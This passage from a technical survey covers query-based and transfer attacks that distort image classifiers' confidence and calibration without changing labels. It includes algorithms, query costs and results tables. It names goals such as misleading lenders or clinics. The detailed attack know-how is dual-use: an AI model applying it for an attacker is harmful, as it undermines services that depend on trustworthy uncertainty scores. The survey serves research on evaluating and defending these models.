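Square Attack saves queries partly by not minimizing the perturbation. Every proposal uses almost the whole perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so a success shows only that $\varepsilon$ was enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that methods that look for the smallest perturbation need significantly more queries. Square Attack can still be combined with bisection over $\varepsilon$, but every run where $\varepsilon$ is too small will use its full allowance of queries.

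### The calibration attack algorithm

Obadinma and colleagues adapted Square Attack to target confidence. Their version minimizes the margin to cause underconfidence, or one minus the confidence to cause overconfidence. Both are measured for the label the model predicted for the original image, whether or not that label was correct. The search rejects any proposal that changes this label, even if the loss falls, and ends when the loss drops below 0.01 or after 1,000 iterations. They also removed Square Attack's striped starting pattern because it tended to change the label immediately.

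These pieces make up four attacks. The underconfidence and overconfidence attacks each apply a single objective to every image. The *maximum miscalibration attack*, like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones, so it needs the true label of every image. A company testing its own model on labelled data has these labels. An outside attacker may have to guess them, although a fraudster applying for a loan knows whether they intend to repay.

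The *random confidence attack* needs no true labels. For each image, it draws a target confidence between $1/K$ and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes, and moves the classifier's confidence up or down towards it. This is meant to produce scores that look reasonable but mean nothing. But the published algorithm stops only if the confidence exactly equals the target, which random jumps will almost never achieve.

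### Results on two image models

Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches using attention instead of convolution. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained versions of both models on each of three data sets: CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), Caltech-101 (101 classes of objects), and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). For each data set, they attacked 500 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and averaged the results over three training runs.

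On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 took 74 queries on average. It lowered the mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.540. Accuracy stayed at 88.1%. The table gives the ECE before and after each attack.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
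|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

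The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six cases. These models' accuracy was higher than their mean confidence, so raising every score brought the two closer together. The ViT on Caltech-101, for example, was 96% accurate with a mean confidence of 0.825. An attacker who pushes every score to 1 produces an ECE equal to the error rate, which is small for an accurate model. The attack can still do harm by making the remaining mistakes look certain. Selective risk would reflect this, but Obadinma and colleagues did not measure it.

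The results of the random confidence attack suggest that its targets had little effect. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, about 12% of random targets lie above the average starting confidence of 0.882. Suppose the search used the target only to choose a direction, then ran until its loss fell below 0.01. About 12% of the images would end near 0.974, the average after the overconfidence attack, and the rest near 0.404, the average after the underconfidence attack. The overall mean would be 0.472, close to the published 0.471. Stopping at the targets would have given a mean of about 0.58. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of the published mean for each of the other five rows. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a search can hit a chosen confidence.

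Against ResNet-50, the overconfidence attack had a median of one query on all three data sets. This is weak evidence that raising confidence is easy, because the search stops as soon as confidence exceeds 0.99 and many images started above that level. On Caltech-101, the average query count for maximum miscalibration (183) is well below the median (287), which is odd because query counts normally have a long upper tail. One possible explanation is that unfinished searches were counted as zeros in the average.

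### Why the error stays below its ceiling

To derive the worst-case ECE given earlier, $1 - q/K$ for accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, give each prediction its own error. This is the distance between its confidence and 1 if it is correct, or between its confidence and 0 if it is wrong. ECE can never exceed the average of these errors, because grouping predictions into bins only lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The predicted class has a probability of at least $1/K$, so a correct prediction contributes at most $1 - 1/K$. A wrong one contributes at most 1. The average is therefore at most

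$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

and maximum miscalibration would reach this value if it succeeded completely. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 the ceiling is 0.991, far above the 0.606 in the experiment.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of iterations, but the stopping rule is at least as important. The underconfidence search ends once the margin is below 0.01, which can happen when two classes each have about half the probability. If every correct prediction ended in such a tie and every wrong one reached a confidence of 1, ECE would be $q/2 + (1 - q)$, or $1 - q/2$. The next table compares this value with the ceiling and the result.

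| Model and data | Ceiling, $1 - q/K$ | Two-way ties, $1 - q/2$ | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.991 | 0.560 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.990 | 0.517 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.977 | 0.514 | 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.991 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.990 | 0.520 | 0.415 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.978 | 0.527 | 0.519 |

On CIFAR-100 the attack did slightly better than two-way ties, because the other 98 classes kept some of the probability. Obadinma and colleagues tried between 100 and 5,000 iterations there, and the gains became minor after about 500. To get much closer to the ceiling, the search would have to replace the margin with an objective that keeps rewarding lower confidence after a tie, such as the entropy objective that Dang and colleagues used on networks of papers.

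On Caltech-101, many searches never reached a tie. A margin below 0.01 implies confidence below 0.505, but ResNet-50's mean confidence after the underconfidence attack was still 0.605. Limited iterations are a plausible explanation here, although the perturbation budget may also have been too small for some images.

### Lowering confidence against raising it

To compare raising and lowering confidence fairly, Obadinma and colleagues selected test images whose confidence was within one percentage point of 0.80 or 0.90. They then counted the queries needed to change the confidence by 0.10 in each direction. The table gives the averages.

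| Model and data | 0.90, lower | 0.90, raise | 0.80, lower | 0.80, raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 39.4 | 225.6 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 11.7 | 98.5 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 883.7 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 264.7 | 700.7 | 149.5 | 323.9 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 31.0 | 235.3 | 16.1 | 140.1 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries in every case, but equal steps in probability are not equal in log-odds. Rising from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 0.81 units of log-odds, while falling to 0.70 takes 0.54, a ratio of 1.5. The ResNet-50 query ratios from 0.80 are 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, so log-odds explain most of the difference. From 0.90, the upward target is 1.00, which softmax never quite reaches. In practice the search could stop at 0.99, which is still three times as far in log-odds as 0.80. The ResNet-50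 ratios of 4.3 to 8.4 are higher than that, as are the ViT's ratios from both starting points on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Something besides the scale of measurement must make the ViT hard to push towards certainty.

The two largest numbers in the table are weak evidence. In both cases the median equals the average, as we would expect if only one or two searches in each run had finished.

This comparison measures effort within a fixed budget, not the size of the smallest sufficient change. It also shows that the search is coarse. CIFAR-100 images meant to fall from 0.90 to 0.80 ended on average at 0.779 with ResNet-50 and 0.761 with the ViT, because the square that crossed the target often went well past it, which usually means the perturbation was larger than necessary.

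### Budget, iterations and model size

Obadinma and colleagues repeated the attacks with five budgets from 0.005 to 0.25. As the budget grew, ECE rose sharply and then levelled off. Miscalibration was severe at 0.05, and in some set-ups at smaller budgets. The underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 gained little from the larger budgets. The search stops when an image reaches a tie, so a curve that is flat once most images have tied reflects the stopping rule more than the model's resistance.

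These attacks run for 1,000 iterations by default, a tenth of Square Attack's usual limit, and even 100 iterations left ResNet-50 badly miscalibrated. An ordinary Square Attack also harms calibration, but it raised ECE less than the maximum miscalibration attack at every number of iterations tested. It also causes an obvious drop in accuracy.

Larger models generally took more queries to attack, though the increase was modest. Under maximum miscalibration on CIFAR-100, the average was 53 queries for an 18-layer ResNet, 73 for a 50-layer one and 81 for a 152-layer one. The larger of two ViTs took 122 queries, and the smaller took 105. The damage did not consistently increase with model size, and the three ResNets ended with ECEs of 0.531, 0.606 and 0.539, respectively. Class imbalance in the training data mattered more. Obadinma and colleagues trained models on versions of CIFAR-100 in which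 the rarest class had a tenth, a fiftieth or a hundredth as many images as the most common one, and the attacks did more harm as the imbalance grew.

### Genetic algorithms

Random search keeps one candidate at a time and can get stuck when every nearby change makes the score worse. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a whole population. For an underconfidence attack it could work like this:

1. Create 20 random perturbations within the budget.
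2. Submit all 20 perturbed images and give each a *fitness*, for instance minus the margin, with a heavy penalty if the label has changed.
3. Choose parents at random, favouring those with high fitness.
4. Make each child by *crossover*, which takes some pixels from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. Apply *mutation*, which changes a few of the child's pixels at random.
6. Replace the population with the children, keep the best parent, and return to step 2.

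Fifty generations of 20 candidates take 1,000 queries, or slightly fewer if the searcher stores the scores of surviving parents. Crossover helps if two perturbations contain useful changes in different parts of the image, because a child can inherit both. The fitness can be any number the searcher can compute, so it can combine several goals.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, used this flexibility to look for inputs with unusual uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the margin from a single run of the network and by the *variation ratio*, which is the share of repeated runs with dropout switched on that disagree with the network's normal prediction. If three of ten dropout runs give another label, the ratio is 0.3. Among inputs produced by existing attack and testing tools, wrongly classified ones mostly had small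 margins and high variation ratios, while correctly classified ones mostly had large margins and low ratios.

Their tool, KuK, evolves inputs that break these patterns, such as a misclassified image with a large margin and a low variation ratio, both of which indicate that the model is sure. Zhang and colleagues produced unusual inputs for four networks on three image data sets. On one network, 97.5% of them evaded a defence, compared with 5.5% of the usual kind. The method suits developers better than outsiders because it needs true labels to identify wrong predictions, and each fitness score takes many dropout runs, which few public services would offer. KuK aims for an unusual combination of scores, so the perturbations it finds need not be close to minimal.

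For a single goal such as a small margin, using a population may not be worth the extra queries. In the ImageNet comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, an evolutionary method that altered a fixed grid of tiles needed 270 queries on average to flip ResNet-50's labels, while Square Attack needed 73. None of these studies made the same comparison for changes in confidence with the label held fixed.

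### Searching in fewer dimensions

Describing the perturbation with far fewer numbers also saves queries. Moon and colleagues divide the image into large blocks and allow only two values for each block and colour channel, plus $\varepsilon$ or minus $\varepsilon$. With blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, a 224 by 224 colour image requires 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 choices instead of 150,528 numbers. The search switches blocks to plus if that improves the loss, then switches some back if that improves it further. When it stops making progress, it splits every block into four and continues at the finer scale. Most attacks end while the blocks are still large.

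Testing every block before every switch would take many queries, so the search records how much each block gained when last tested. It retests the block with the largest recorded gain and switches it if it is still ahead of the others. This shortcut is exact if gains never grow as more blocks are switched, but that isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels and a logistic model, in which switching one pixel raises the loss by 0.57 and switching the other afterwards raises it by 1.43. The shortcut can therefore pass over a block whose gain has grown since its last test. In the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, this method averaged 722 queries against the network Inception v3, and Square Attack averaged 197.

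*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) describes an early search for "holes" in a dropout network's uncertainty, meaning places far from all the training data where the network is still confident. Gal and Smith used images of handwritten digits and an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses each image to a point on a plane and another that turns any point on the plane back into an image. They laid a grid over the plane, decoded each grid point into an image, and measured the dropout network's uncertainty on that image. Then they sorted the points by distance from the nearest training example and took the farthest ones on which the network was confident. The decoded images were "garbage" that didn't look like any digit.

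This search used only the model's reported uncertainty, with no gradients. It succeeded in 76% of attempts, where success meant a garbage image with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 60% for a simple gradient attack. With only 15 images, the difference amounts to two or three images. The search also did the opposite of minimizing changes, since Gal and Smith preferred the points farthest from real data. A search for minimal changes could instead take, from the grid points with the desired uncertainty, the one nearest a particular digit. But the decoder reproduces the original digit only approximately, so the image would change even without any movement on the plane. Grids also quickly become impractical as dimensions are added, since 100 steps along each axis make 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four.

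A search can propose written instructions instead of changes to pixels or coordinates. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) use a language model to suggest three edits to a photograph, one to the background, one to the weather, and one to the material or colour of objects. An image generator makes the edits, and the search queries the classifier with each result. The most damaging edit guides the next suggestions. The search also tries adding the other edits to it one by one, keeping each only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. With at most 100 queries per image, the method flipped more labels than four earlier attacks on all eight classifiers tested.

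Song and colleagues score each edit by the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Until the label flips, this score is the margin with its sign reversed, so a version that stopped before the flip would be an underconfidence attack. Its perturbations would be small only in that a sentence can describe them, since an edit such as adding fog alters nearly every pixel.

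## Estimating the gradient from queries

Random search uses each answer only to decide whether to keep a change to the input, but the answer also shows how much the uncertainty score changed. Dividing that amount by the distance between the two inputs gives the approximate slope of the uncertainty in that direction. A searcher who measures slopes in enough directions can estimate the gradient and follow it much as someone with white-box access would.

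### One input value at a time

Let $u(x)$ be any uncertainty measure that the searcher can compute from the returned probabilities, such as predictive entropy. A two-sided *finite difference* estimates its slope for the $i$-th input value:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{u(x+h e_i)-u(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. If raising a pixel value by 0.001 gives an entropy of 0.3912 and lowering it by 0.001 gives 0.3908, the slope is 0.0004/0.002, or 0.2.

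Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked image classifiers in *ZOO* using this formula with a step of 0.0001. They differentiated the log-probability of the original class minus that of its strongest rival. With the sign reversed, this gap is a measure of uncertainty. They call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Confidence and entropy are almost flat there, so a search for high entropy could begin with the log gap and switch to entropy once the probabilities are closer together.

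The main drawback is the number of queries. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. One-sided differences, which reuse the score of the unchanged image, take 3,073 but are less accurate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues count 536,406 queries per gradient for the network Inception v3, whose inputs have 268,203 values. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that one commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, one gradient would cost about $15 for the 32 by 32 image and $1,290 for an Inception v3 input.

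ZOO estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 input values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries (256 in total), changes those values and picks again. It minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a weighted loss, so it favours changes that are both small and effective. A loan application with 20 numerical entries doesn't need this sampling, since its full gradient takes only 40 queries.

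### All the values at once

*Natural evolution strategies* (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues brought to black-box attacks, change every input value in each query. The searcher draws $m$ random directions $v_j$ from a normal distribution, measures the slope along each, and averages the directions with the slopes as weights:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2mh}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[u(x+h v_j)-u(x-h v_j)\bigr]\,v_j$$

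Each direction contains a small part of the true gradient and a large unrelated part, and the unrelated parts tend to cancel in the average. *Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA) uses almost the same formula, but sets each entry of $v_j$ to +1 or −1 at random. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used SPSA to break several published defences.

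If uncertainty is roughly linear near the input, the cosine of the angle between the NES estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/(m+n)}$ for $n$ input values. For the small image, this is 0.13 with 50 pairs of queries and 0.71 with 3,072 pairs. With the same 6,144 queries, coordinate-wise differences would recover the gradient almost exactly. Random directions still save queries because the search can move after the first 100, and the errors of successive steps partly cancel. The remaining errors make the perturbation longer than necessary.

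Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, trying to make Inception v3 output a randomly chosen wrong label within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. NES succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, while earlier methods had needed on the order of millions. SPSA can require just as many queries as NES. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) ran it for 100 steps with 256 samples per step, or 51,200 queries per image if each sample is a pair. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and ZOO, and believe the choice between such methods matters relatively little.

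### Estimating only the signs

Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget often use only the sign of each slope, because they move every pixel by the same amount. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, therefore estimate the signs directly. Their method, SignHunter, looks for the list of signs $s$ that solves

$$\max_{s\in\{-1,+1\}^n} u(x+h s)$$

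The method starts with a random guess at the gradient's signs. It flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip only if the score improves. Suppose an image has four pixels, and raising each one by $h$ changes the entropy by 0.03, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.01.

| Query | Signs tried | Change in entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | +0.01 | starting guess |
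| 2 | − − − − | −0.01 | reject |
| 3 | − − + + | −0.07 | reject |
| 4 | + + − − | +0.07 | keep |

The method finds the best signs in four queries here because pixels with the same sign are next to each other. In the worst case, it has to go down to single pixels, which takes 8,191 flips for the 3,072 values of the small image. Testing the signs one by one would take only 3,073 queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a completed search does at least as well as a single signed step along the true gradient if differences in the score approximate its slopes well.

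Most searches stop much earlier, because an attack can succeed even when many signs are wrong. In their tests on three networks, getting the signs right for the 30% of pixels with the steepest slopes was enough to change about 70% of the labels. They did not measure how many correct signs are needed to reach a particular confidence.

### Taking the step

With an estimate in hand, the searcher moves the input and then brings it back within the limits:

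$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\bigr)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the *projection*, which replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed one. With a budget of 0.05, a pixel that started at 0.98 must stay between 0.93 and 1. To make the model more certain, the searcher subtracts the step instead of adding it. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the searcher moves along $\hat g$ itself.

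Checking that the label is unchanged takes one more query after each step. If the label has changed, the searcher can return to the previous input and halve $\alpha$ without estimating the gradient again.

### Measuring fewer directions

The number of queries per step depends on how many directions the searcher measures, not directly on the number of pixels. The table lists query counts for two-sided differences on the small image, using illustrative numbers of components, random directions and surrogates.

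| Directions | Number | Queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every input value | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, for each colour | 192 | 384 |
| Principal components of similar images | 100 | 200 |
| Random directions | 50 | 100 |
| Gradients of surrogate models | 5 | 10 |

Moving a block of pixels together measures the sum of their slopes. This works well if neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, but opposite slopes cancel. ZOO similarly searches for a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to 299 by 299, which reduces the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. When progress stalls, it continues at 64 by 64 and concentrates on the regions that have changed most. *AutoZOOM* (2018) replaces the enlargement with the decoder of an autoencoder.

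*Principal components* are the directions in which a collection of images varies most. A search restricted to them misses any part of the gradient outside them, which may well include fine, noise-like patterns. *QEBA* (2020) instead computes the principal components of a surrogate model's gradients, for searches that receive only labels. *Subspace Attack* (2019) uses the gradients of surrogate models directly as the directions to query. By the cosine formula above, one surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.2 to the hidden model's gradient is as useful as about 128 random pairs, or 256 queries. A surrogate for an uncertainty search has to be uncertain on the same inputs as the hidden model, which agreement on labels doesn't guarantee.

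*Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that a standard least-squares estimate is, in a certain sense, optimal if the searcher knows nothing about the gradient in advance. The paper's own method, usually called Bandits, exploits the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that nearby pixels tend to have similar slopes. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at a time. This improved success rates and query counts by a factor of two to six over the best methods of 2018.

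Reusing old scores is less successful. Jansen (2022), in *An Empirical Look at Gradient-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared each new score with one from the previous step, so each direction took one query instead of two. In tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing, this was not a workable way to save queries. Both the image and the random direction change between the two scores, which adds error to the estimated slope.

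### When the score is noisy

A finite difference divides by a small number, so it magnifies noise in the scores. Suppose a service averages 30 random dropout passes, and the passes vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average has a standard error of 0.10/√30, or about 0.018, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.026. A central difference with a step of 0.001 divides this by 0.002, so each coordinate's estimated slope has a standard error of about 13.

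In the logistic model at a confidence of 0.90, the steepest slope is 0.18. If 3,072 input values contribute equally, each has a slope of about 0.003. The noise is about 4,000 times larger, so even the sign of the estimate is nearly random.

Using a hundred times as many passes reduces the error only tenfold, to 1.3, and reducing it to 0.003 would take about 15 million times as many. A step 100 times larger reduces the error to 0.13 without any extra passes, but the estimate then averages over any curvature within the step. This hardly matters in the logistic model, where a step of 0.5 along the gradient gives a slope of 0.193 instead of 0.180, though a deep network may curve more sharply. Spread over the small image, a step of 0.5 changes each value by only 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness levels.

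Changing all the values together also strengthens the signal. With the same $h$ of 0.001, a typical NES direction moves the image 55 times as far as a single-coordinate change, and the noise is about 70 times the signal instead of 4,000 times. At this noise level, SPSA would also need larger steps or a great many samples, although Uesato and colleagues say it suits noisy functions.

*Common random numbers* are the best remedy where available. The searcher uses the same dropout choices for both scores, so most of the noise cancels when the scores are subtracted. If the slope's standard deviation across passes is as large as the slope itself, averaging 30 shared passes leaves a standard error of only 18%, however small the step. A developer can arrange this by fixing the random seed, but an outsider usually can't. The final input needs testing with fresh dropout choices, because the search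 may have found a change that works only with the choices it used.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) analyses noise that a service adds on purpose. It derives an error in the log-gap slope proportional to the noise variance divided by the step. This error is a bias in the average estimate, and it stays limited because the bracketed difference in the formula shrinks along with the step. The random scatter, however, grows without limit as the step shrinks. Logarithms also magnify noise in small probabilities. A standard error of 0.018 is 2% of a probability of 0.90 but 26% of a runner-up's 0.07. A searcher who repeats queries should therefore average the probabilities before taking logarithms, which reduces both the scatter and the bias.

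### When the score is rounded

Repeating a query does not reduce rounding error, because it returns the same number each time. For a coordinate with a slope of 0.003, a two-sided step of 0.001 changes the confidence by about 0.0000065. If the service reports two decimals, both scores almost always round to the same value and the estimate is exactly zero. If they fall on either side of a rounding point, the estimate is 0.01/0.002 = 5, about 1,500 times too large. Taking logarithms afterwards cannot recover the lost digits, and a reported probability of 0.00 makes the log gap infinite.

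Inputs can also be rounded. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores brightness in units of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Saving an image in this format rounds away ZOO's step of 0.0001, so both queries submit the same file.

Larger steps help with both problems. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SignHunter in which each trial changes every value by the full budget. Flipping half the signs can then change the score by far more than 0.01, though flipping a single pixel's sign usually can't. Some services distort their scores to mislead such searches, as in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

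### Label changes and uncertainty

The most query-efficient methods now change labels with a few hundred queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per image and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Bandits succeeded on 98.0% of images with an average of 186 queries, SignHunter on 99.0% with 230, and Square Attack on 99.4% with 112. The gap between Bandits and Square Attack was wider on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where Bandits succeeded on 87.1% of images with an average of 252 queries and Square Attack on 99.5% with 134. These averages exclude failed runs, which makes Bandits look more efficient than it is.

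Other recent work, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, runs NES, SignHunter and four other attacks on the compressed image inside a diffusion model, a generative model that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. With 720 queries per image, their basic method reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on surrogates. They set no limit on the final change in the pixels, so the method is better suited to finding natural-looking images than minimal changes. Song and colleagues note that many methods that use prior knowledge depend on a similar surrogate or need extra training.

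All these tests of ZOO, NES, SPSA, Bandits and SignHunter counted a changed label as success. None tested whether a method could reach a given confidence or entropy while keeping the label fixed. Javeri and colleagues' attacks minimise the margin, so the results partly apply to underconfidence attacks but provide no evidence about raising confidence.

The methods that researchers have tried on uncertainty do not estimate the gradient from queries. Obadinma and colleagues use random search, and Galil and El-Yaniv take the gradient of a surrogate ensemble's confidence. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* estimates gradients of entropy by sampling, but it samples networks whose parameters the attacker knows and differentiates each one. Part of its procedure would be useful in a query-based version. To reach a target entropy, it minimises the squared difference between the current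 entropy and the target. The gradient of this squared difference is twice the difference times the gradient of the entropy. The procedure estimates these two factors from separate random samples, because errors shared between them would bias their product.

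## Working without confidence scores

When a service returns only the predicted label, the searcher can't see the confidence score they want to change. They can instead compute confidence on a surrogate model, or query the hidden model until its label changes. For some networks, confidence can also be inferred from response time.

### The Attack on Confidence Estimation

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation treats each image as follows:

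1. Submit the image to the hidden model and note the predicted label.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's confidence in that label, and keep only its sign for each pixel value.
3. If the label is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If the label is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Submit the new image. If the label is the same, return this image and stop.
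5. If the label has changed, halve ε and repeat from step 3 with the same signs. After 15 failed tries, return the original image.

The main experiments use an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks as the surrogate because earlier research found that perturbations made on ensembles transfer well. Step 2 uses the hidden model's label even when the surrogate predicts a different one.

Each image requires 2 to 16 queries, while random search with access to confidence scores required about 70 on CIFAR-100. The surrogate requires the most resources. Here it consisted of ten trained ImageNet networks.

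The attack accepts the first step that keeps the label, so it finds neither the smallest perturbation nor the most harmful one. For example, a logistic model with one feature of weight 2 and a starting confidence of 0.90 has its decision boundary 1.10 away. If ε starts at 2, the first step crosses the boundary and the second, at 1, lowers confidence to 0.55. If ε starts at 3, the steps at 3 and 1.5 both cross, and the third, at 0.75, lowers confidence only to 0.67, so the larger starting value does less damage.

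### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three starting values of ε. Its last two columns give reference points calculated from each network's error rate $r$. A score that ranks predictions at random has an AURC of $r$, because the share of mistakes among accepted predictions is the same at every threshold. The worst possible score ranks every mistake above every correct prediction. Selective risk is then 1 until coverage reaches $r$, and $r$ divided by coverage after that, which averages to $r(1+\ln(1/r))$.

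| Hidden model | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 265 | 617 |

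Accuracy stayed the same in every case because the algorithm never returns an image whose label has changed. The attack degraded ResNet50's confidence scores most, as expected with a surrogate made up of ResNet50s. The other four rows are a better guide to attacking an unknown architecture. In those rows, the confidence scores still ranked predictions better than random at a budget of 0.005, but worse than random at 0.05.

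The smallest budget has little practical use. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level, so rounding to 8 bits would remove it.

A larger budget sometimes did less harm. When VGG16 made predictions for more than about 60% of the images, its selective risk was higher at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a single long step can move the image out of the region where the original gradient is still useful, and suggest many short steps instead. Halving the step also leaves some of the budget unused, since the average step at ε = 0.05 was only 0.021 to 0.029.

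### Ensembles and dropout

Galil and El-Yaniv found a hidden ensemble of five ResNet50s harder to mislead than a single ResNet50. They attacked the ensemble with two surrogates, one made of other ResNet50s and the other of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks. Ranking the ensemble's predictions at random would give an AURC of 224.

| Surrogate | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
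| Different architectures | 63.8 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
| Matching architecture | 63.8 | 279.1 | 381.0 |

At the smaller budget, the matching surrogate made a useful score misleading, while the other surrogate only made it less useful. Even the mismatched surrogates were trained on the same ImageNet task as the hidden model. An outsider attacking a private medical model would rarely have such a close surrogate.

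For Monte Carlo dropout, the hidden model's uncertainty was its predictive entropy over 30 passes, but the attack still targeted the softmax confidence of surrogates without dropout. At ε = 0.05, AURC rose from 94.5 to 275.2 for MobileNetV2 and from 86.1 to 261.1 for VGG16. These values are lower than the 317.8 and 298.2 reached without dropout, but about what a random ranking would give. Using 10 passes instead of 30 made almost no difference.

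### When the true labels are unknown

Step 3 of the attack needs the true label. An attacker who wants to flood a clinic with referrals doesn't need it, because they can lower every score. For an attacker who wants to reverse the ranking, Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using an accurate model of their own in place of the true label. They also point out that some attackers' goals don't depend on the true label. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence whenever the model approves a loan and lower it whenever the model refuses one.

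Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested another substitute in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four models that answer questions about images, on three question sets. The attack had full access to the models, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and kept the written answer identical. They measured the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score.

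With true labels, the attack lowered the median of this measure over seven kinds of confidence score from at least 0.72 to at most 0.09 in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Without true labels, the attacker lowered the scores that started high and raised those that started low, which brought the measure to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two kinds of score tested. The attack still reversed the ranking, though much less completely. A searcher who sees only predicted labels would also have to estimate the starting confidence, which would probably weaken the attack further.

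### Transfer without a label check

Obadinma and colleagues made underconfidence perturbations for a Vision Transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100 and applied them unchanged to a ResNet-50 and to an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of a ResNet-50 and a ViT.

| Target | Method used on the ViT | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no attack | 0.051 | 0.916 |
| ResNet-50 | random search | 0.104 | 0.780 |
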